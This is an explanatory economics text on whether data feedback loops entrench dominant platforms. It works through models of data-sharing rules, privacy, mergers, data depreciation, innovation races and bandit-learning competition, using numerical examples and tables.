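Suppose the incumbent has finished learning and its product is worth 10. The entrant's product is worth 4 without data and 14 after one period of sales. If δ = 0.9 and there is no sharing rule, the entrant wins immediately by pricing 6 below cost, and customers get a net benefit of 10 − c in every period.

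Now suppose a regulator announces that the incumbent must hand over its data at the end of the first period. The entrant will get the data whether it sells anything or not, so it stops selling below cost. The incumbent wins the first period by charging 6 above cost, which leaves customers with 4 − c. From the second period on, the entrant has the data and wins, but customers get 10 − c, the same as without the rule. Overall, the rule leaves customers 6 worse off and each firm 6 better off. Total value rises by 6 because people use a better product in the first period.

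Suppose instead that the entrant's product were worth 0 without data and 10 with it. Without the data-sharing rule, the entrant would never sell below cost, because catching up would bring it no profit, so the incumbent would charge 10 above cost forever. With the rule, the products would become identical after one period and the price would fall to cost, so customers would gain 10 in every later period. Sharing helps customers most when the rival is too far behind to compete hard without it. The harm from sharing also depends on the discounts that the rule removes, and a search engine that is already free has less room to offer them.

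Sharing can also affect how much data firms produce. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* considers two firms that pool data from machines such as robots. When the price of their output is fixed, each firm deploys too few machines at first, because it ignores how much its data would help the other. Pooling leads to more early machines than keeping the data separate if the curve is still steep at the pooled amount of data, because the extra productivity makes more machines worthwhile. If the curve has almost flattened, pooling leads to fewer, because each firm can rely on its rival's data. Fang and Kim (2026), in *Data Neutrality, Data Supply, and Market Competition*, also find that a strong rule giving other firms access to a platform's data can reduce the data available, because the platform has less reason to produce and refine it.

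### Privacy rules and mergers

A privacy rule that applies equally to all firms can favour the firm that already has the data. Hagiu and Wright point out that an incumbent with nothing left to learn loses nothing when customers start withholding their data, while an entrant learns more slowly.

In the earlier example, the entrant's learning was worth 0, then 6, then 12, and it beat an incumbent whose learning was worth 10. If a privacy rule halves what the entrant learns in each period, the sequence becomes 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. With δ = 0.9, the entrant's average falls from 10.26 to 9.29, and the incumbent now wins. Customers' net benefit, excluding standalone value, falls from 10 − c to about 2.9 − c per period, because the losing offer now comes from an entrant with no data. This calculation leaves out the value of privacy itself, which might outweigh the loss. It also assumes that the incumbent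 keeps its old data. A rule that applied only to the incumbent could help the entrant.

A firm can also get data by buying another company, and Hagiu and Wright include such acquisitions in their published article. *Data-Driven Mergers* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2023) uses a different model, in which data from one market are useful in another. For instance, a company that sells fitness trackers might merge with one that offers health advice. If the tracker data improve the advice, the merger benefits customers in both markets when the companies could not have traded the data without merging, but harms those customers when the companies could have done so. A competition authority would therefore need to know whether the companies could realistically have licensed the data instead.

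The result is different if the second company uses the data to get more money from its customers, for example by charging each person the most they will pay. The merger then helps people who buy trackers and harms those who buy the advice. One likely reason tracker buyers benefit is that each one becomes more valuable to the merged company, so it offers them a better deal. Someone who buys both products could gain or lose overall.

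## When a better product beats a larger store of data

The fourth premise, that a data lead lasts, holds only if the leading firm keeps replacing outdated data. It needs users to supply new data, and a rival with a better product may be taking those users. Halaburda and colleagues model this competition for free services, such as search engines, where an entrant can't pay people to join while it learns.

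### A lead that has to be refilled

Users' tastes lie along the same line as in the simplest duopoly, with the entrant, A, at 0 and the incumbent, B, at 1, and θ again measures how much people care which platform they use. Without data, A's service is worth v − 1 more than B's. Each period works like this:

1. Users compare the two services as they are now and pick one. They can switch at no cost next period, so they have no reason to look ahead.
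2. Each platform collects data in proportion to its market share, one unit if it serves everyone. The data improve its service straight away.
3. The data keep a fraction γ of their value for the next period, even if the users who supplied them have left.

Each unit of data makes the service worth β more to every user. B starts with D0 units and A with none. Halaburda and colleagues assume that β is below θ, so users' expectations alone can't tip the market within a period, and any tipping comes from the build-up of data.

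Suppose B ended the last period with G more units of data than A. Of this lead, γG survives, and A's share is now

x = 1/2 + [(v − 1) − βγG] / (2(θ − β)).

This is the earlier duopoly formula, with the value of B's surviving lead subtracted from A's lead in quality. During the period B collects 1 − x units and A collects x, so B's lead becomes γG + (1 − 2x). It stays the same size if the new data exactly replace the value that the old data lost, which means 1 − 2x = (1 − γ)G. Putting in the formula for x, and starting from G = D0, gives

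βγD0 − (v − 1) = (1 − γ)(θ − β)D0.

Solving for β gives the threshold

β = (v − 1)/D0 + θ(1 − γ).

If β is below the threshold, B collects too little data to maintain its lead, and A's share grows, which shrinks the lead further. If β is above the threshold, B's lead grows. Halaburda and colleagues prove that a platform that gains share in one period keeps gaining until the market settles.

With v = 1.1, γ = 0.5, D0 = 0.5 and θ = 1, the threshold is 0.1/0.5 + 0.5 = 0.7. A's share then changes as follows.

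| β | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.6, the incumbent has 56% of users in the first period, but the entrant overtakes it in the third and has every user by the eighth. A firm that relies on old data can therefore lose the market even when it has a majority. A majority for the entrant is a much better sign that it will win, because it can only get more than half of users if β is below the threshold.

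A larger stock of data helps the incumbent, but only up to a point. If B had served everyone for one period before A arrived, D0 would be 1 and the threshold would fall to 0.6. If B had served everyone for a very long time, its stock would approach 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 and the threshold would approach 0.55, below which the incumbent loses however much old data it has.

Halaburda and colleagues motivate their model with the chatbot market in 2025, when ChatGPT and Gemini lost share to smaller rivals such as Perplexity and Claude. The model can explain this shift, but the same shift could happen if chatbots hardly depended on usage data.

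### How fast data lose their value

If the two services are equally good without data, v − 1 is zero and the threshold is just θ(1 − γ). B's lead then grows if

β/θ > 1 − γ,

and otherwise fades until the platforms split the market equally. The left side is the feedback strength and the right side is the share of their value that data lose each period. So ageing can remove a leader's advantage without any help from a better rival, even though the leader collects the most fresh data, but only if the feedback is weak enough. If data lost half their value in seven years, for instance, they would lose about 9% a year, and a lead would grow at any feedback strength above 0.09.

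The rate at which data age probably differs a good deal between products. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, found that text from different Reddit forums loses relevance at different speeds. They argue that when data age quickly, a continuous flow of data is worth more than a fixed stock, and a growing user base helps a firm keep its advantage. In the model of Halaburda and colleagues, fast ageing favours the better product, because the firm that attracts users today gets the new data.

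A single γ also doesn't explain why data lose value. Bhutani, Ordonez and Veldkamp (2025), in *The Missing Value of Data*, measure a firm's data by the quality of its revenue forecasts and let their model determine the rate of depreciation. Halaburda and colleagues choose the rate in advance, so their model can't show whether a firm could slow the depreciation by collecting different data.

### Why stronger tastes help the entrant

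The threshold rises with θ, so greater differentiation between the incumbent's and the entrant's products makes it easier for the entrant to win.

At the threshold in the example, the user at position 0.375 is indifferent between A and B. A suits this user better, but B has more data. If tastes become stronger, the better match matters more and this user moves to A. Increasing θ from 1 to 1.2 raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. With β = 0.75, this increase would therefore change the winner from the incumbent to the entrant.

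The effect reverses when data matter so little that the platforms share the market in the long run. A then has more than half of the users, so the indifferent user is closer to B. Stronger tastes help whichever platform has the smaller share at the point where users are undecided, so at β = 0.3 the same rise in θ cuts A's long-run share from 62.5% to 58%.

### Where the market settles

If A keeps a share x in every period, its data settle at x/(1 − γ). Each point of market share is then worth β/(1 − γ) instead of β, which is twice as much in the example. A market can therefore tip over several periods even though β/θ is well below 1. With the same numbers as before, the long-run outcomes are:

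| Benefit of data, β | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Both platforms survive, and A has more than half of the users |
| 0.45 to 0.7 | A serves everyone |
| Exactly 0.7 | A keeps 37.5%, but any disturbance would tip the market |
| Above 0.7 | B serves everyone |

Once β is above 0.55, either platform could keep the whole market if it already had it. In models that assume the network effect, expectations often determine which of these outcomes occurs. For example, Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel (2016) found that either the better or the worse platform can dominate when competition has no end date. In the newer model, the incumbent's starting stock of data determines the outcome.

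The winner can keep part of its advantage instead of passing it all on to users. Halaburda and colleagues also let the platforms in their model sell personal data, which users dislike. At β = 0.6, A can make each user worse off by almost 0.05, half its quality lead, and still win. At β = 0.8, B can make users worse off by the same amount and still win. At the threshold, neither platform can do this at all, so users are safest from this harm when the contest is close.

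These limits apply while the incumbent's lead is still D0. A platform that waits for its lead to grow can impose a larger cost. At β = 0.6, once A has served everyone for a long time, it could impose a cost of 0.3 without losing any users, even though its service, apart from the data, would then be worse than B's.

### Sharing once and sharing always

Suppose β is 0.8, so that B would have every user by the second period without intervention. If a regulator makes B give A a copy of its initial data, B loses its data lead and the two services differ only in quality. A then gets 75% of users in the first period, collects more data than B, and has every user in the second. The market still ends in a monopoly, but the better service now holds it. If B had been the better service, it would have kept the market despite the transfer.

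If both platforms must share all their data in every period, they always have the same stock of data, and β cancels out of users' comparison. A's share stays at 1/2 + (v − 1)/(2θ), or 55%. Compatible telephone networks gave the same result. Nobody is worse off than under a monopoly by A, because each service still learns from everyone and the 45% who prefer B can use it.

Halaburda and colleagues call continuous sharing a rather extreme policy and offer it as a benchmark. It would require platforms to give up intellectual property indefinitely and could create privacy and security problems that their model omits. The model also holds constant the part of each service's quality that doesn't depend on data, so it can't show whether sharing would make firms try less hard to improve.

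A leader is unlikely to agree to such an exchange, since its share in the example would fall from 100% to 45%. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) describes the general problem. Exchanging data could improve the products of close competitors the most, because they are trying to make the same predictions about the same customers. But market share depends on relative performance, so a firm can improve its product through the exchange and still lose customers.

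### More valuable data: help or harm for the incumbent?

In Hagiu and Wright's model, more valuable new data can reduce the incumbent's advantage. But in the model of Halaburda and colleagues, a higher β strengthens the incumbent, partly because it raises the value of both the incumbent's old data and new data.

But the disagreement remains even if β changes only for new data. At the threshold in the example, B's stock is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If that value stays fixed, B still wins at β = 0.8 and A still wins at β = 0.6.

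Halaburda and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Hagiu and Wright's to users' tastes. In Hagiu and Wright's model, customers are identical, so an entrant that wins them collects all the new data and catches up faster if those data are more valuable. When tastes differ, both platforms keep some users, and the larger platform collects more data. Near the threshold, the incumbent is the larger platform, so it gains more than the entrant when new data become more valuable.

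In Hagiu and Wright's model, more valuable future data help the entrant only because it can charge less now and recover the money later. This result, too, therefore applies better to software sold to businesses than to free search.

### When data make improvement cheaper

Data can also help a firm work out what to improve. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, study a race between two firms in which user data lower the cost of innovation. If firm 1's quality is Δ higher than firm 2's, its market share is (1 + Δ)/2, so a lead of 1 gives it everyone. Using the products is free, and each user brings in 1 per period, for example from advertising. The firms take turns to innovate. Raising quality by x costs

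kx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

where D is the firm's market share in the previous period, k measures how hard innovation is, and α, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much data matter. A firm that had every user pays only the first part.

One more unit of quality wins half of the market, so it brings in 1/2. A firm that thinks only about this period's profit improves its product until the next bit of quality would cost more than that, which gives x = [1/2 − α(1 − D)]/k. With α = 0.4, k = 1 and two equal firms at the start, the race goes like this:

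| Round | Firm 1 improves by | Firm 1's share | Firm 2 improves by | Firm 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 65% | 0.24 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.23 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 74% | 0.20 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 81% | 0.18 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 92% | 0.13 | 85% |
| 6 | 0.29 | 100% | 0.10 | 95% |
| 7 onwards | 0.10 | 100% | 0.10 | 95% |

Firm 1 wins only because it moves first. If firm 2 had started with a quality lead of more than about 0.14, it would have won. Any change in the starting gap grows by a factor of 1 + α/(2k), here 1.2, each turn until one firm has all the users. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove a similar result for firms that look ahead. As the competition gets longer, the range of starting positions from which both firms always keep some users shrinks towards zero.

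Innovation slows down after the market tips. In the example, firm 2 makes a small improvement to win 5% of users, and firm 1 then cancels it out. If firm 1 cared about future profits, it would improve its product by slightly more than that. Once its lead passed 1.01, firm 2 could no longer profit by coming back for one period, and both could stop innovating. If α is at least 1/2, coming back is never profitable, because a firm with no users must spend more on each improvement than it earns from it. The leader's data then keep rivals out without improving the product.

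A new firm with better technology can win despite having less data, but its advantage has to be large. If its technology is only as good as the incumbent's, it needs more than half of the market immediately after launch. The incumbent might instead buy a firm with better technology, which would combine that technology with the larger store of data but leave the incumbent without a competitor.

A leader can also use its data to enter another market. Prüfer and Schottmüller give the example of Google Maps, which could use the many searches for places that people had typed into Google. They call such markets connected and predict a domino effect, in which dominating one market helps a firm dominate the next.

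### What sharing does to the race

If the firms share their user data, the second part of the cost disappears for both. In the example, each firm then improves its product by 0.5 at every turn, five times as much as after tipping, and firm 1's share alternates between 75% and 50%. Hagiu and Wright's entrant competes less hard when it expects to receive data, because it no longer needs to pay to attract customers to learn from. In this model, the data are a free by-product and receiving them makes the next improvement cheaper, so the weaker firm tries harder to improve its product.

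Sharing data can't always keep two firms in the market. If innovation is very cheap, or the firms care a lot about future profits, one firm may improve its product so much in a single turn that it takes every user, even when both firms have the same data.

The overall effect on welfare is also uncertain. Users get better products, and more of them can use the firm that suits them, but two firms spend money on innovation instead of one. Prüfer and Schottmüller's numerical results suggest that the benefits are larger when α is high, which is also when a leader has the most to lose by sharing its data.

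### Attacking the assumptions

The tipping result depends most on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that with a limit, the leader would eventually run out of improvements and the follower could catch up. A sceptic can point to smart thermostats, which soon have all the data they need. Search is harder to classify. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) found in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* that a small search engine gained almost nothing from more data on popular queries but a lot from more data on rare ones.

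The result also depends on past improvements lasting. In this model only the previous period's data lower costs, so data become useless even faster than in the model of Halaburda and colleagues. The leader stays ahead because it has already used its earlier data to improve its product. Prüfer and Schottmüller also consider a version in which quality decays. In the worked example, differences between the firms still grow if quality loses less than 20% per turn. The proof for firms that look ahead covers losses of up to about 9.5%. With decay, a monopolist has to keep innovating to stay ahead, but only a little.

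The prediction that a monopolist will stop innovating is weaker than the prediction that the market will tip, because it assumes that total demand is fixed. Under that assumption, a firm that already has every user gains nothing by improving its product. But people may search more often when search improves, which would give even a monopolist a reason to keep improving it.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) objects to treating data as a barrier to entry. It argues that if data are a barrier because they improve a product, then any improvement by an incumbent is a barrier, and firms would have to compete less for there to be more competitors. This is a good argument against penalising a firm for having a better product, but it doesn't answer Prüfer and Schottmüller's concern that the leader's data discourage rivals so much that nobody improves the product any more.

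A rival might also find a substitute for the leader's data. Prüfer and Schottmüller argue that a rival can hire the leader's engineers, but the leader will still have the data. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) discusses a possible solution proposed by Gal and Lynskey, in which firms use artificially generated data to replace or extend small collections of real data. But the paper also points out that an incumbent has advantages in making synthetic data too, and may be able to produce more of it or make it more precise.

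## Platforms that must experiment on the users they compete for

In the models so far, a firm learns a fixed amount from each user. In practice, firms choose how much to learn, and exploring more can drive users away. Aridor and colleagues study whether competition leads firms to adopt better or worse ways of learning. They combine theorems that Mansour, Slivkins and Wu published in 2018 with simulations from 2019.

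### Two firms with the same problem

Both firms face the same bandit problem, such as which result page to show for a query, and each option satisfies a fixed share of users. Each round works like this:

1. A new user arrives and picks a firm.
2. The firm's algorithm picks an option to show.
3. The user is either satisfied or not, and only that firm sees the result.

Each firm commits to a bandit algorithm before the first user arrives and tries to attract as many users as possible. When a user chooses one firm, its rival doesn't even learn that the user came.

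Users choose by comparing their estimates of the two firms' quality. Aridor and colleagues consider three rules, in which ε is a small probability.

| Rule | Chance that a user picks the firm that looks better |
|---|---|
| Strict choice ("HardMax") | 1 |
| Strict choice with some random users ("HardMax&Random") | 1 − ε |
| Smooth choice ("SoftMax") | Just over 1/2 if the firms look almost equal, rising with the gap to at most 1 − ε |

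In the theorems, users know both firms' algorithms and their own place in the queue, and they share the firms' initial beliefs about the options. They get no information about how either firm has performed, so they work out what each firm would give them on average. In the simulations, users know none of this and compare the firms' reputations, defined as the average satisfaction of each firm's last 100 users.

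The network effect in this model is endogenous, because its strength depends on which algorithms the firms choose. A larger firm has a better product only if its algorithm has made good use of the extra results. If the algorithm always showed the same page, the product would improve no more with a million users than with one.

### Why the greedy firm wins

Suppose everyone knows that page A satisfies 60% of visitors. Page B is new and equally likely to satisfy 90% or 10% of them, an average of 50%. A greedy firm shows A to everyone, while an exploring firm shows B to its first visitor and then shows whichever page looks better.

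If that first visitor likes B, the chance that B is the good page rises to 90%, and its expected satisfaction rate rises to 82%. If not, the firm goes back to A. The second visitor to the exploring firm therefore has an expected satisfaction rate of 0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 60% = 71%. One experiment lowers the expected satisfaction rate by 10 percentage points for one visitor and raises it by at least 11 for every later visitor.

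But under strict choice the experiment never happens. The first user compares 60% with 50% and picks the greedy firm. The second user can work this out, so knows that the exploring firm has had no visitors and still offers 50%, and also picks the greedy firm. Every later user does the same, so the exploring firm never gets the one visitor it needs and all users get 60% forever.

The general proof follows the same lines. Suppose firm 1 is greedy, and firm 2's algorithm behaves identically until its nth visitor, when it may pick an option that looks worse. Before that point the firms look equally good, so users choose between them at random. When the nth user arrives, all the earlier users may have gone to firm 1 or, with equal probability, to firm 2. In the first case, this user would get the best-looking option at firm 1. In the second, the user might get a worse one at firm 2. In every other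 case the two firms offer the same. Firm 1 is therefore better on average, and under strict choice the nth user picks it even if the difference is very small.

After that, firm 2 can't recover. More data can only improve a greedy choice on average, so firm 1's expected quality never falls, while firm 2's stays the same because nobody visits. Aridor and colleagues call this the "sudden-death" property. Because of it, a firm that uses the greedy algorithm is guaranteed at least half of the users on average, whatever its rival does, and in the only equilibrium both firms use it.

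The outcome also depends heavily on what users do when they see no difference between the firms. If they always pick firm 1, it can keep the whole market without learning anything, by showing the option that looked best at the start. If they only lean towards firm 1, it can still get all but the first few users, as long as it begins greedily and its expected quality never falls. The default search engine on a phone could benefit from this tendency.

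### A few users who choose at random

If 10% of users pick a firm by tossing a coin, because they don't know or don't care which is better, each firm gets at least 5% of users (ε = 0.05), and the exploring firm will eventually get its first user. Other users can't see when this happens, but they can calculate how likely it is. By the time the 14th user arrives, there is a 49% chance that the exploring firm has served someone. Its expected satisfaction rate, averaged over both possibilities, is then 60.3%, just above the greedy firm's 60%. From then on, everyone who isn't choosing at random goes to the exploring firm.

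Under the general theorem, a much better algorithm wins all the non-random users after an initial period. An algorithm is much better if its average loss per user (how far it falls short of the best option) after εn/2 users is less than half the other algorithm's after n users. With ε = 0.05 and n = 1,000, its loss after 25 users must be less than half its rival's after 1,000.

The initial period can be very long. Suppose the better algorithm adapts its exploration, so that its loss after n users is 1/√n. Its rival explores in separate rounds and has a loss of 1/n^(1/3). The condition then holds only after about four million users. If the rival is instead a greedy firm with a constant loss of 0.1, the condition holds after 16,000 users. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the better algorithm may win much earlier, as the exploring firm does in the example.

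A firm can also beat a good algorithm with a diluted copy of it. The copy makes a greedy choice for some of its users and discards their data, so it needs more users to learn the same amount. When the original starts to explore, the copy looks slightly better and attracts all the users who don't choose at random. If ε = 0.05, the copy then has 95% of the market. Even if it discards the data from 94% of its users, it still learns from 5.7% of the market, compared with 5% for the original.

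This often leaves the market without a stable outcome. A slightly greedier copy can beat any algorithm that explores, but two greedy firms aren't stable either, because over a long enough period one of them would gain by switching to a much better algorithm. Aridor and colleagues reply that firms realistically choose among a few broad types of algorithm and don't fine-tune them against a rival. If one type is much better than the others, both firms choose it.

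### When small differences win few users

Under smooth choice, a firm that looks slightly worse loses only a few users. The effect is similar in the simplest duopoly, where users' tastes lie along a line, because most users won't switch to a firm that suits them less for a tiny gain in quality. A firm that explores therefore keeps learning while it looks worse, and later catches up.

When users respond smoothly, the gap between the firms shrinks as both improve, and each gets close to half of the users. The better algorithm no longer has to overcome a large shortage of data, so it can win even if it is only somewhat better. But if both algorithms eventually find the best option, the winner's share falls back towards one half, leaving it with hardly any lasting advantage. Under strict choice, the same learning problem gives one firm the whole market.

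*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) uses a related rule for prediction models, in which users sometimes follow a fixed preference for one platform and otherwise pick the platform that predicts best for them. Loyal users keep a weaker platform supplied with data, as users who choose at random do, but they may differ from everyone else, so what the platform learns from them may not apply to other users.

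### Too little competition and too much

Aridor and colleagues relate these results to the idea that innovation is highest at a moderate level of competition, a pattern known as an inverted U. The idea dates back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's work in 1942. Here, innovation means adopting a better learning algorithm, and competition is tougher when users respond more sharply to differences in quality.

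| How users choose | Do firms adopt the better algorithm? |
|---|---|
| Strictly by quality | No |
| Strictly, with some random users | Yes, if it is much better |
| Smoothly | Yes, even if it is only somewhat better |
| Entirely at random | No, because quality doesn't affect market share |

In this model, the drawback of innovation is that a firm loses users while it experiments, whereas in most economic accounts of the inverted U it is the cost of research.

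The model supports the strong-competition half of the curve better than the weak-competition half. The theorems show that competition that is too strong discourages exploration because of how firms lose users. But weak competition discourages it only because firms in the model care about nothing except market share. If a monopolist earned more from satisfied users, it would choose the best algorithm available. Aridor and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such a monopolist would serve users better than two competing firms because it would learn from all of them.

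### Two thousand simulated users

The theorems mostly describe the long run, and users in them can't react to a firm's actual results. The simulations remove both limits. In them, two firms choose among 10 options. Each firm first serves some users of its own to build a reputation, a period called the warm start. The firms then compete for 2,000 users, who always go to the firm with the better reputation.

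Aridor and colleagues tested three algorithms. The first is greedy. The second, epsilon-greedy, is also greedy but shows a random option to 5% of users. The third and most advanced, Thompson sampling, draws a random satisfaction rate for each option from the range that is plausible given its data, then shows the option with the highest draw. Like UCB1, it therefore returns to options with little data.

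They also used three types of problem, with 1,000 random draws of each:

- In the needle-in-a-haystack problem, one option satisfies 70% of users and the other nine satisfy 50%.
- In the uniform problem, the rates are spread evenly between 25% and 75%.
- In the heavy-tailed problem, many options are very good or very bad.

When one firm uses Thompson sampling and the other is greedy, the Thompson firm's average market share is as follows.

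| Warm start | Heavy-tailed | Needle in a haystack | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 users | 31% | 68% | 44% |
| 250 users | 72% | 62% | 52% |
| 500 users | 75% | 65% | 58% |

Without competition, Thompson sampling does better than the greedy algorithm on all three problems in the long run. But on the heavy-tailed problem, it tries options that may be very bad on its first users. With a warm start of 20 users, or two per option, it is still trying them when the competition begins, and it loses most of the market. With a warm start of 250, much of the experimenting is over by then. In the needle-in-a-haystack problem, no option is very bad, so exploring does users little harm and Thompson sampling wins from the start.

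Individual contests are more lopsided than the averages suggest. In a second set of runs of the heavy-tailed contest with the short warm start, the Thompson firm's average share was 29%, and the variance between runs was 0.20. The variance would have been 0.21 if one firm had taken every user in every run. The Thompson firm therefore won nearly the whole market in roughly three runs out of ten and almost no users in the rest.

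### The death spiral

To measure how quickly a market tips, Aridor and colleagues recorded the last time a user picked a different firm from the previous user. On the heavy-tailed problem with the short warm start, the last switch came after an average of 68 out of 2,000 users. The median was 0, so one firm got every user in at least half of the runs. With a warm start of 500 users, the average rose to 610.

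Aridor and colleagues take these low numbers as strong evidence of the death spiral, in which a firm loses users, learns more slowly, and then loses more users. The numbers do show that the market tips very early, but a lack of data need not be the cause. A firm's reputation in this model depends on its last 100 users. If nobody visits, its reputation can't change, and it can attract users again only if its rival's reputation falls below its own. When one firm gets every user from the beginning, a gradual spiral has no time to develop.

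Random users also help the Thompson firm here, but slowly. When 10% of users chose at random on the heavy-tailed problem, the firm's share against a greedy rival was 43% after 2,000 users, 66% after 5,000 and 76% after 10,000. Without random users, it stayed at about 30%. Random users work like a warm start spread over the whole contest, so the effect is slow to build. The first 2,000 users include only 200 who choose at random, and the two firms have to share them.

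Users also did no better, and sometimes slightly worse, when Aridor and colleagues increased the number of greedy firms that started together, even though each extra firm was another chance for one of them to find the best option and attract all the users.

### What a head start is worth

Next, Aridor and colleagues let one firm, the incumbent, serve 200 users before the other entered. On the heavy-tailed problem, the entrant won the following shares of later users.

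| Entrant's algorithm | Against Thompson sampling | Against epsilon-greedy | Against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.3% | 8% | 17% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 4.5% | 25% | 23% |
| Greedy | 12% | 36% | 30% |

The incumbent does best with Thompson sampling, whatever the entrant chooses. It can experiment while it is alone without losing users to a rival, so it has a good product by the time the entrant arrives. The entrant does best with the greedy algorithm because it has to look good to users immediately. Incumbents also prefer Thompson sampling on the other two problems if the head start is long enough, but on the needle-in-a-haystack problem the entrant does better by exploring too.

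Users lose the least in this arrangement. Their total satisfaction is close to what they would get if a single firm served everyone with Thompson sampling, and higher than when two greedy firms start together. The early monopoly therefore encourages better learning but also makes the market very hard to enter.

Longer head starts show how much depends on the algorithm. Against an incumbent on the heavy-tailed problem, a greedy entrant wins these shares:

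| Incumbent's head start | Incumbent uses Thompson sampling | Incumbent is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 50% |
| 50 users | 39% | 33% |
| 200 users | 12% | 30% |
| 300 users | 10% | 29% |
| 500 users | 9% | 30% |

A greedy incumbent gains almost nothing from having 500 early users instead of 50. By the 50th user it has usually settled on one option, and further users only confirm its existing estimate of that option. With Thompson sampling, the same extra users cut the entrant's share from 39% to 9%. In a model with one learning curve for both firms, 500 users would provide the same amount of data under either algorithm.

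### Data or reputation?

A head start gives the incumbent a data advantage, because its algorithm has more data, and a reputation advantage, because users already have evidence that it is good. To separate the two, Aridor and colleagues reran the contest in two altered forms. In one, they erased everything the incumbent's algorithm had learned while it was alone but let the firm keep its reputation. In the other, they let the algorithm keep the data but had users ignore the results from that period.

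The table gives the incumbent's share against a greedy entrant on the heavy-tailed problem, after a head start of 200 users.

| What the incumbent keeps | Incumbent uses Thompson sampling | Incumbent is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (both firms start together) | 31% | 50% |
| Reputation only | 66% | 67% |
| Data only | 85% | 67% |
| Both | 88% | 70% |

With Thompson sampling, the data advantage is worth 54 percentage points and the reputation advantage 35. For a greedy incumbent, each is worth 17. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better exploration increases the data advantage by producing more useful data, but can reduce the reputation advantage by making the firm look worse in the short run.

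The incumbent's advantages from early data and reputation largely overlap, since having both helps it only slightly more than having the data alone. Taking away the early data would therefore not make the contest equal, because the incumbent would still win about two thirds of users on reputation.

### Why returns to data can mislead

Several economists, including Hal Varian, have argued that data feedback loops are weak because each extra piece of data improves a product less than the one before. Aridor and colleagues object that this work measures learning in isolation, with no rival to take a firm's users. An earlier paper, *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019), reported that competition turned a small data advantage into a large difference in market share.

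The objection is right about what such studies can show. The strength of the feedback depends on how much extra users improve the product and how many people the improvement attracts. Suppose ten more points of market share would raise a search engine's click rate by only 0.2 percentage points. If each 0.1 point of click rate wins one point of market share, the ten points bring two more, and the feedback soon dies out. If each 0.1 point wins six, they bring twelve, and the market tips. A study that measured only the effect of data on clicks would get the same result in both markets.

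The simulations are weaker evidence that small leads matter in mature markets. With a head start of 200 users, the incumbent has 220 when the entrant has 20. That gives it eleven times as much data, or 22 users per option instead of two, at the stage when learning is fastest. Two search engines that have each served billions of queries are in a very different position. The simulated users also switch in response to the slightest difference in reputation. The data advantage was smaller on the other problems. For a Thompson incumbent facing a greedy entrant, it was worth 24 points on the uniform problem and 14 on the needle-in-a-haystack problem.

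An algorithm's average performance in isolation can also be a misleading guide to whether it will win users. Epsilon-greedy ends up with a better average reputation than the greedy algorithm, but on the heavy-tailed problem the greedy firm wins 63% of users against it after the short warm start, and 56% even after the longest. A greedy algorithm either finds the best option and loses nothing to experiments, or gets stuck on a bad one and does much worse. For example, if it were one point ahead in 60% of markets and ten points behind in the other 40%, its average would be 3.4 points lower, but it would still win most markets.

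Firms often compare algorithms with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one version or the other. Such a test also differs from competition, because the worse version keeps receiving users. The two versions may learn from the same data, a case that *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) models. A greedy version can then use what an exploring version discovers, and may look better than it would if it learned only from its own data. Rival firms that pooled their data would face a similar problem. In the example with pages A and B, both firms would offer 71% after one experiment, so each would prefer the other to run it.

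### How bad is a greedy firm?

If competition makes firms learn greedily, the harm depends on how often greedy learning fails. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when it fails in problems where the algorithm knows something about how the options are related.

A greedy algorithm can get stuck if there is what the paper calls a decoy, a false picture of the options in which an inferior option is the best one and has its true satisfaction rate. In the earlier example, suppose page B actually satisfies 90% of visitors. The picture in which it satisfies 10% is a decoy, because it makes A the best page and is right about A. A greedy firm that believes this picture will never discover its mistake, however many people it shows page A.

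There is no decoy if knowing the rate of each inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. For instance, if a firm knows that the rates of two pages add up to 120% and learns that one satisfies 50% of visitors, it also knows that the other satisfies 70%. The greedy algorithm then succeeds, but so would almost any sensible algorithm.

Slivkins and colleagues find that greedy learning fails in nearly all cases of several standard problems. The main exception is when a firm knows something about each user and serves a sufficiently varied population. The firm may then show a page to the group it suits best often enough to learn how well it would suit others, without deliberate experiments. This also requires the effects of users' characteristics to follow a simple formula, such as a straight line. Search engines serve very varied users, so competition may do less harm there than the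 basic model suggests. Formally, an algorithm also fails if it has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck forever, so getting stuck can be rare in practice.

### Short-sighted users, free products and firms that ignore their rivals

Users in the model care only about their own next result. Aridor and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because one person usually has too little influence on a platform to make planning worthwhile. Someone who expected to return many times might still try the exploring firm in the example, losing 10 points once to gain 11 on each later visit.

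Even users who think a few choices ahead may not explore enough. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies people who each make several choices in a row, such as someone trying different ways of getting an AI system to write a CV. There are no competing firms, and everyone sees all earlier results. People have a reason to explore, because they can use what they learn in their remaining choices. But for any fixed number of choices per person, there is some chance that early bad luck makes the better option look so poor that nobody expects another try to be worth the effort, and everyone gives up on it. The result assumes that each attempt takes a little time or effort, and that people can stop whenever they like.

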